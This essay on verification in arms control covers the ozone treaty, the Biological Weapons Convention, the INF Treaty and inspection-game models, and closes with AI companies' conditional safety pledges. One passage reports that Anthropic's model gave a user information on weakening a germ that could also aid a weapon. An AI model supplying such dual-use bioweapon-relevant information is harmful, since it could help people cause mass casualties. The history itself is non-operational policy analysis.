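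The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that keeps the air over Antarctica cold. If the cuts had depended on the hole's size each year, as McKitrick's tax would depend on temperature, governments would have had an argument for relaxing them one year and tightening them the next. The parties instead regulate production, which they can control and measure, and leave the panels to judge the trend.

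Those judgements depend on long-term measurements, and the network that collects them is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. With fewer measurements, scientists would find it harder to tell a passing cold spell from a failure of the treaty.

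## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

Scientists traced the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China because the gas drifted from there to their instruments, but a laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria for a weapon need not release anything, and its equipment can look just like a vaccine maker's. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons that spread disease but does not provide for inspectors. The United States signed it believing that such weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union also signed it, then secretly expanded the largest biological weapons programme anyone has discovered.

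### Why the United States gave up its weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

In *A Farewell to Germs*, a reconstruction of the decision, Jonathan Tucker (2002) writes that officials doubted commanders would find much use for a weapon that takes days to work, depends on the wind and could infect their own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled the president saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

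The other main worry was that poorer states might acquire the weapons, which were cheap compared with nuclear bombs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Nixon's aide Henry Kissinger, argued that a country rich enough to have nuclear weapons should want mass killing to stay expensive. Other governments would take an American programme as a sign that germ weapons were worth having. Nixon was also facing criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

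These arguments are consistent only if the weapons were worth little to the United States but more to some other countries, because their spread would not have mattered if they were useless to everyone. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that a cloud of germs could infect people over a very large area, but officials judged that this added little to a nuclear arsenal. It was natural to expect the Soviet Union, which also had one, to reach the same conclusion.

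Experts still have similar doubts about biological weapons. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes them in its analysis *Trump-Xi Summit* as potentially devastating and cheap to produce but slow and unpredictable.

### Identical duties

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted a single ban on both until March 1971. Governments began signing the Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in 1975.

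Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any it already has. As INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* explains, this wording has helped the treaty survive scientific progress because it covers any agent that lacks a peaceful purpose. The wording also makes breaches hard to identify, since someone who finds a tank of anthrax bacteria still has to work out whether the owner wants to make a weapon or test a vaccine.

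A government that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. The Convention set up no organisation to collect declarations or visit sites.

The parties could accept the same duties for different reasons. Western governments insisted on verification for chemical weapons, which armies had used in war and still kept, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectors. Nixon cared little about the biological treaty and called it "silly" on a White House tape, which Tucker and Erin Mahan quote in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009).

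### Why the Soviet Union signed

Historians have little documentary evidence of why Soviet leaders signed, so accounts of their motives rest mainly on the testimony of people who left the country. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the foreign ministry wanted the treaty for its propaganda value. By his account, the military refused to give up its weapons but told the diplomats to sign because nobody could check compliance.

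Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The public evidence for this is incomplete. If he is right, the false reports gave the Soviet Union another reason to break the treaty.

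Soviet scientists had also told their leaders that genetics would make better weapons possible. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Alibek, who became its deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. That figure depends heavily on defectors' accounts, as does much of what is known about which germs the scientists turned into weapons. Defectors may exaggerate their own importance or repeat what others told them.

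Evidence besides their testimony shows that the programme existed. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, draws on papers kept by Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official, including a May 1990 memorandum to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. American officials who visited a former Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in 1995 found fermenters several storeys high, built to produce anthrax in wartime.

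### The price of not looking

Suppose countries A and S each promise not to build a certain weapon. A thinks the weapon is nearly useless, so it estimates that a secret Soviet-style programme in S would do A only 10 units of harm. For the same reason, A thinks S has little reason to cheat and puts the chance at 10%. A's expected loss is therefore 1 unit. Inspections that prevented half of all breaches would reduce that loss by 0.5 units. If A would lose 5 units in money and exposed secrets by accepting inspections, it would not ask for them.

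S thinks the weapon is worth 50 to it and intends to build it. If A would actually suffer harm of 100, inspections would be worth 50 to A, a hundred times what A estimates. A has underestimated the harm and the chance of cheating by a factor of ten each, and the two errors multiply. A makes both errors because it has a low opinion of the weapon.

Without inspections, S easily satisfies its participation constraint, because it gives up nothing, risks some embarrassment and gains if other countries disarm. If inspections were certain to stop it, S would lose the 50 and would sign only if the treaty were worth more than that. The weak treaty therefore attracts the party that most needs watching. A keeps its promise without enforcement because it doesn't want the weapon, and it may wrongly assume that S will do the same.

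A cares little about verification because it thinks a breach would hardly matter, much as B in the opening bargain cared little about the size of the penalty.

The American position was less foolish than it looks. The United States had already given up its weapons, so it lost nothing more by signing and had no stockpile to offer in exchange for inspections. The treaty also served the aim of keeping the weapons from spreading. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports on the current talks, notes that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared, and credits the Convention with a major part in this. It is hard to tell how many governments would have wanted them anyway.

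*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) argues that an agreement on AI first needs a shared perception of the risk, which Lewis says earlier arms agreements had. The Convention shows that governments can sign without sharing a view of the weapon, although Soviet conduct suggests that they may need a shared view to keep the agreement.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Convention gave American officials no right to go and look. Meselson, whose advice had helped bring about the American renunciation, considered the Soviet explanation plausible for years.

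Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson went to the city with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

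The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores. Such a small leak could have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows. So even if inspectors had found the source in 1979, they would have had to examine the laboratory's stocks and plans to prove a breach.

### Defectors, an admission and visits that stopped

The decisive information came from people who worked at the Soviet institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev's government in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet institutes. According to Hoffman, a technician at one of them told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory worked on smallpox, and senior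 staff then denied it.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and banned further offensive work. Russia told the United Nations that the offensive programme had continued until March of that year, seventeen years after the Convention took effect. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with visits to military sites to follow.

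Russia let visitors into civilian institutes but never into the military laboratories, where suspicion was strongest. It also used its right to visit American companies, and one of the sites it chose was a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The US Army had built the plant during the Second World War to make biological weapons, but that history was not evidence of what Pfizer was making there in 1994. The process had gradually stopped by the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has publicly assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

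The three governments' agreement had no penalty for refusing a visit. Yeltsin's admission had eased some of the pressure on Russia, and neither Britain nor the United States wanted to endanger Russia's cooperation on nuclear weapons by pressing harder.

### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Convention. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no amendment could make it acceptable.

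The Americans argued that inspections would miss most violations, because a cheater could work at an undeclared site or clean its equipment before visitors arrived. The Pentagon had some evidence for this from an exercise in which a team bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada without attracting attention. A clean report might then give a cheater undeserved respectability. The Americans also argued that visits would expose trade secrets and weaknesses in their defences against germ attacks. The United States stood to lose the most because it had the largest biotechnology industry.

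This last objection depends on people treating a clean report as proof of innocence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating, and that a visit would catch a cheater one time in ten. After a clean visit, it should lower its estimate only to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it needed to deter cheating, even if it could not detect every case. A cheater would have to invent declarations that stayed consistent for years, and each visit would carry some risk of exposure through a mistake or an indiscreet technician. Biopreparat had hidden behind the kind of civilian institutes that governments would have had to declare. Supporters also pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial plants under rules that let companies protect their secrets. Some accused the United States of weakening the visits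 during the negotiations and then criticizing them as weak.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Other governments had no way to confirm this, and critics suspected that the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol partly to protect such projects.

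The critics had a good case that some inspection would be better than none, but the Soviet record also supports part of the American argument. Visits alone might not have exposed Biopreparat, since the experts who went in 1991 already had Pasechnik's information. The United States had earlier opposed inspection because it thought the weapons were useless. By 2001 it took the danger seriously, but it opposed these inspections because it thought they would reveal too little about cheaters and too much about everyone else, a trade-off that also arises in nuclear arms control.

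### President Trump's AI system

The parties did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the proposal to risky virus research, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic.

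The speech surprised diplomats who remembered 2001. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation, called it a meaningful shift in rhetoric and noted that Russia had quickly described the idea as "brilliant". But neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke on the subject at an event in Geneva. UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics for discussion. DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI. Officials avoided a question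 about how to establish that the system worked.

DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in March, in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, that his department was trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term". But CBW Events reported that when the working group met in August, the group had received only one working paper, which came from Iran and was on another subject.

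The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could process large amounts of verification data faster than people can. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, 2026) argues that it can assist but not replace human judgement about compliance. However, a government that hides a laboratory will also leave it out of the data it supplies, and software cannot make up for missing access. Lewis notes that remote verification is difficult without consent. His example is the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, partly because of a soil sample. He describes it as a suspected biological weapons site, but American officials had actually said that it was making an ingredient for nerve gas, and the evidence remains disputed.

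Even with full access, inspectors would still have to determine what the research was for. NTI observes that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. It describes how the AI company Anthropic, when looking for misuse of its models, had to combine technical clues with signs such as whether users hid their identity or location. In one case, Anthropic's model gave a user information because the research was explicitly about weakening a germ, although the work could also have contributed to a weapon.

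### The working group in late 2026

The working group operates by consensus, so any party can block its report. It failed to finish in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and continued into 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. These agreements are provisional until the delegates accept the whole report.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of the most contested remaining subjects. Some countries want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. On verification, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding", although DiNanno had told the Senate that arms control treaties must be verifiable and enforceable. India wanted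 any arrangement to apply equally to every party. Russia and Iran had objected to the draft at earlier sessions.

The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Under the draft that The Trench describes, an agreement would create another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be binding, but would not itself introduce inspections.

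## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty: a ban with inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It also allowed each country to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, whereas the earlier ban on biological weapons, which both had joined, did not provide for inspectors. The treaty grew out of an American offer made in 1981, which several of the officials involved had expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

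### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to respond with 572 American missiles, a mix of Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, and to offer talks in the meantime. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013), huge protests followed. On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow would have given up more than a thousand existing missiles in return for the United States cancelling a planned deployment.

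Eight days before the speech, the head of the CIA's arms control staff briefed the agency's director. His memorandum, *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), reported a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable and in the American interest. Washington therefore put two political aims first, keeping allied governments willing to accept the missiles and convincing the public that Soviet stubbornness was blocking arms control.

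The historian Lawrence Wittner collects similar testimony in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, called the offer "a formula for stalemate" that would let the deployment go ahead. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, at first opposed it because he feared that the Soviets would accept. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that it was not negotiable and would look like propaganda. A State Department official told a peace activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

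Others wanted the offer to succeed. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that Reagan saw zero as the ideal outcome, and Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that some officials denied having designed the plan to be rejected. It is also unclear whether Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the offer, meant it as a trick. According to the CIA memorandum, Perle believed that the allies would eventually refuse the missiles and that the planned deployment made little military sense. If he did, he had little to lose from Soviet agreement. The memorandum is better evidence than the later recollections because it was written before the outcome was known, but it shows only that officials did not expect an acceptable deal. They may still have wanted one.

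For the officials who expected a refusal, the offer seemed as cheap to make as DuPont's conditional promise to stop producing CFCs.

The American negotiator, Paul Nitze, had almost no room to compromise. In the summer of 1982, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a plan. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, the United States would have given up the Pershing II but kept some cruise missiles. Both governments rejected the plan. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

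### Why Gorbachev accepted

Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985 and at first offered cuts in these missiles only as part of a package. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to eliminate them in Europe. But Gorbachev insisted that Reagan also accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against missiles, and Reagan refused.

Gorbachev separated the issues four months later. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (National Security Archive, 2019) summarizes a memorandum in which his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that only a major concession could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Politburo discussed this step the day after the memorandum, and its minutes are published as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Yegor Ligachev said that cutting the missiles would win over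 public opinion without weakening Soviet defences. Gorbachev worried about losing a means of delaying SDI, but he also said there would be no war with Britain or France and that removing the missiles "would change absolutely nothing here". The Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing, and several speakers wanted something to offset the bad impression.

Soviet commanders also had a military reason to agree, because they considered the American missiles especially threatening for their short flight time to Soviet targets. But many commanders objected when Gorbachev added the SS-23 to the ban. They said this new missile could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the range under discussion. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 SS-23s.

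The last large change was to extend the ban worldwide. The Reykjavik terms would have left each side 100 warheads outside Europe. Perle told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that accepting the 100 warheads had been a foolish mistake, and that the United States later had to lower its verification standards to get rid of the remaining missiles. But the worldwide ban made verification easier in one respect. A limit of 100 warheads would have allowed the Soviet Union about 33 SS-20s, which carried three each. Under a worldwide ban, inspectors who found an SS-20 after the deadline would not have to check whether it was one of the allowed missiles.

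### Different fears about the same missiles

The treaty imposed the same ban on both countries, but its supporters had different reasons to want it:

| Who | What they feared | What the treaty did for them |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet commanders | A Pershing II strike with only minutes of warning | Removed the Pershing IIs |
| American officials | SS-20s that NATO could not match from European soil | Removed the SS-20s, including those in Asia |
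| Protesters in Western Europe | A nuclear war fought on their territory | Removed both sides' missiles |
| West European governments | Soviet pressure that the United States might not resist | Removed the SS-20s, but also the American missiles meant to reassure them |

The last row shows why some allies hesitated. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was the most doubtful of NATO's leaders, while Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, was more favourable. Kohl agreed in August 1987 to scrap his country's Pershing missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Henry Kissinger had warned in Moscow that abolishing nuclear missiles would leave Western Europe facing larger Soviet conventional forces.

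The two governments accepted the same duty for different reasons, like the neighbours who kept fuel away from their fence. They did not have to agree on whether the SS-20 or the Pershing II was the greater danger. The treaty also had the same weakness as the neighbours' agreement, since either government's reason could stop applying while the other's remained.

### How the inspections worked

Each government first told the other how many missiles and launchers it had, where it kept them and what they looked like. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) reproduces the treaty text, which includes this data in a memorandum. The parties had to update the data every six months. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect in June 1988, inspectors carried out baseline inspections, visiting the declared bases and support sites to count what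 was there.

Inspectors from each side then watched and took notes as the other destroyed its missiles. Crews burned or exploded rocket stages, cut up cruise missiles and crushed other parts. The Soviet Union also destroyed some of its SS-20s by launching them. Before destroying a missile, either government could remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment, so the treaty eliminated the missiles but not the explosive material in their warheads.

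The numbers of missiles destroyed were very unequal:

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| **Total** | **1,846** | **846** |

Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the same total, 2,692, and dates the destruction of the last declared SS-20 to 11 May 1991.

To discourage anyone from hiding missiles, each side could also demand short-notice inspections of declared sites, including sites that had closed. The inspecting side had to give at least 16 hours' warning that a team was coming but could wait until the team had landed to name the site. The hosts then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could carry out 20 of these inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could also visit the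 allied countries where either side had kept its missiles, with those countries' consent.

Factories posed a harder problem because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked large vehicles leaving it, day and night. An X-ray device measured the second stage inside its container, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing much else about the SS-25. Up to eight times a year, inspectors could also have a container opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

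The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to run the American side of the inspections. The agency began with about 40 people, and there were more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to an encyclopedia entry on the agency published with *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A joint commission dealt with practical disputes. The U.S. State Department counted 26 meetings in thirteen years and 16 amendments to the inspection procedures. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled, but the ban had no end date.

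### How much inspection is enough

No inspector could promise to find every hidden missile. A simple inspection game shows why inspectors don't have to. Suppose that cheating gains a country 10 if nobody notices and leaves it 40 worse off than compliance if somebody does. If d is the chance of detection, the country expects

(1 − d) × 10 − d × 40 = 10 − 50d

This is zero when d is 0.2, so cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 20%. In general, the chance has to be at least

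gain / (gain + penalty)

The penalty here is the cheater's net loss. If the country kept its gain of 10 after being caught and then suffered a punishment of 40, its net loss would be 30 and the threshold would rise to 25%.

People who disagree about the value of cheating will therefore disagree about inspections. The table keeps the penalty at 40 and assumes that each inspection has an independent 5% chance of exposing a breach:

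| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 5 |
| 40 | 50% | 14 |
| 160 | 80% | 32 |

If two negotiators disagree only about how useful a hidden missile would be, the one who thinks it would be almost useless will be content with one inspection, while the one who thinks it could decide a war will want 32. On these assumptions, the treaty's early quota of 20 short-notice inspections would give a 64% chance of detection, which would satisfy some people but not others. Whether inspections deter a cheater depends on how much it thinks it would gain, and the inspecting government has to guess this. American officials misjudged Soviet interest in germ weapons because they judged the weapons by American needs.

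The standard version of the game also gives the inspector a choice. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and always finds any breach, and finding one is worth 20 to the inspector. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is at least 5%. If inspections deter all cheating, the inspector has no reason to keep paying for them, but once it stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to inspect 20% of the time and the country to cheat 5% of the time. Raising the penalty to 90 would cut the rate of inspection to 10%, but the country would still cheat 5% of the time.

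An inspector can do better by committing to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, because cheating is then never worth the risk. A permanent agency and a yearly quota help it keep this commitment by making inspection routine, so that a government does not stop as soon as it sees a run of clean results.

### What else inspectors might see

Countries often don't welcome extensive inspection, even though the game suggests they should because it makes a profitable agreement possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an inspector looking for banned missiles may also learn where a base is weak or how a permitted weapon works. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

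In their model, one country may secretly arm and the other may watch it. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the first country complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other country notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 100, G is 500 and k is 10. If λ is 10%, τ must be at least a third. If faster work raises λ to 15%, τ must be at least 59%.

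Security sets an upper limit on τ. Suppose the watching country gains 30 from the agreement, and each 10 percentage points of detection give it military information worth 5. It would rather keep the agreement as long as τ is below 60%, so any level between a third and 60% suits both sides. If the same access revealed information worth 15, the limit would fall to 20%, below the minimum of a third, and no level of inspection would work.

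Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, whose limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would expose what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it had also hidden his weapons programmes. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had banned weapons.

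The INF talks included two attempts at the same agreement. In the first, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet officers might inspect factories working on stealth aircraft. By 1987 the two sides had narrowed the inspections to declared sites and one factory gate each, with a sensor that revealed little, and both judged the risk acceptable.

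### Objections to the trade-off

The comparison between the two rounds is imperfect because they differed in more than inspection. If the American government made an offer in 1981 that it expected Moscow to refuse, the first round could have failed regardless of what inspectors were allowed to see. The second round also had a new Soviet leader. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Gorbachev's circle concluded that the military had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Different people were now judging how much the secrets in the factories mattered, though the secrets themselves had hardly changed.

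In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics. She argues that leadership changes and social unrest create uncertainty that can make agreements possible. States that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. This seems to describe Washington's response to Gorbachev fairly well.

Another explanation is that governments choose what to limit according to who benefits. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers pursue several at once. The zero option fits this explanation well, since under it the Soviet Union would give up far more missiles than the United States. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it at less expense, so ambition alone does not rule out a deal. Ambition can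 still rule out the deals that the other side would accept.

The arms races they study account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. That figure shows how important their cases are, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspectors caused 40% of the world's arming. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make the argument more specific by asking how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how closely those uses are mixed. The first affects how much inspectors must see, and the second affects what else they will learn. The same two questions arise with AI chips.

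The model also assumes that a compliant country never appears to be cheating and that detected cheating is punished. Its creators say that a few false alarms would not change the results much. The dispute that ended the treaty gave reason to doubt both assumptions.

### The 9M729 missile

By the mid-2000s, Russian leaders disliked the treaty because countries near Russia were acquiring missiles that it barred Russia from having. According to American intelligence, Russia began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at about that time. The treaty let a country test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, alleged that Russia had first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a shorter range. Each test might look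 legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range.

American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* follows the dispute through the State Department's annual reports from 2014 to 2018. At first the reports did not name the missile, and Russia said it did not know which one the United States meant. After Washington named it in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres.

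In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign visitors the missile's container and launcher. American diplomats stayed away because a static display could not prove how far the missile flew. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a cruise missile from a related type of launcher on land. The test did not prove that the Romanian site could do the same, but it made Russia's worry easier to understand.

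In October 2025, Reuters, citing Ukrainian officials, reported that Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, the American accusation about the missile's range was correct.

### Detecting a breach and responding to it

The United States detected the 9M729 by its own means, without help from inspectors, who had left in 2001. Even if they had stayed, they would probably have missed the missile by watching the gate at Votkinsk, because another company designed it. The United States was slow to detect it, since the first tests took place several years before the accusation, but it knew about the missile before Russia deployed it.

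Intelligence agencies knew about the tests but could not easily convince others, because they did not want to reveal how they had tracked them. Several NATO governments remained cautious until late 2018. Coe and Vaynman mention research on this dilemma, in which a government that publishes its evidence may lose the ability to collect more.

Washington's response was also weak for several years. It complained, called meetings of the treaty's commission and considered military options, while Russia finished its tests and deployed the missile. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, had asked in 1961 what governments would do after they detected a violation. He thought a violator might count on democracies to doubt the evidence or to avoid the expense of responding. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often keeps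 to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

In the inspection game, if a detected cheater loses only 2 instead of 40, a gain of 10 makes cheating worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 83%. If the cheater also keeps the gain, as Russia kept its missile, and the punishment is less than 10, cheating is worthwhile even when detection is certain, so better inspection cannot deter it.

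Some delay was reasonable, since a hasty and mistaken accusation could have destroyed the treaty. The available responses were also unattractive. New American missiles in Europe would have needed countries willing to host them, and leaving the treaty would have freed Russia from the ban it was breaking.

### China, withdrawal and Russia's later statements

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. He blamed Russia's breach but also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August that year.

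China had never joined the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate it if China were a member. In 2007, Russia and the United States had jointly invited other countries to join, but China had little reason to accept. It would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles, while the United States could keep its own missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not limit. The ban had been a response to fears about a war in Europe. As American planners worried more about a war in Asia, they placed more value on the missiles the treaty prohibited.

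The withdrawal therefore did little to punish Russia, because it removed a legal limit that Moscow no longer wanted. It also suited American planners for reasons unrelated to the 9M729. Both governments had once expected to do better with the treaty than without it, but by 2019 neither seemed to expect this any longer.

Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed the 9M729 was already in place. The promise also left Russia to decide when its condition had been met. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that it had been met and that Russia no longer considered itself bound. The ministry cited an American launcher in the Philippines and plans for missiles in Germany, among other deployments. In January 2026 the Russian defence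 ministry announced that it had fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine.

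## Conditional safety pledges by AI companies

AI companies have made conditional promises and judge for themselves whether the conditions are met, as Russia did with its 2019 promise on intermediate-range missiles. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if its AI model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delay its work until they are in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early and influential if-then commitment in 2023 and withdrew the central part of it in February 2026.

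### A tripwire for weapons advice

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of conditional safety pledges in 2023 and explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise.

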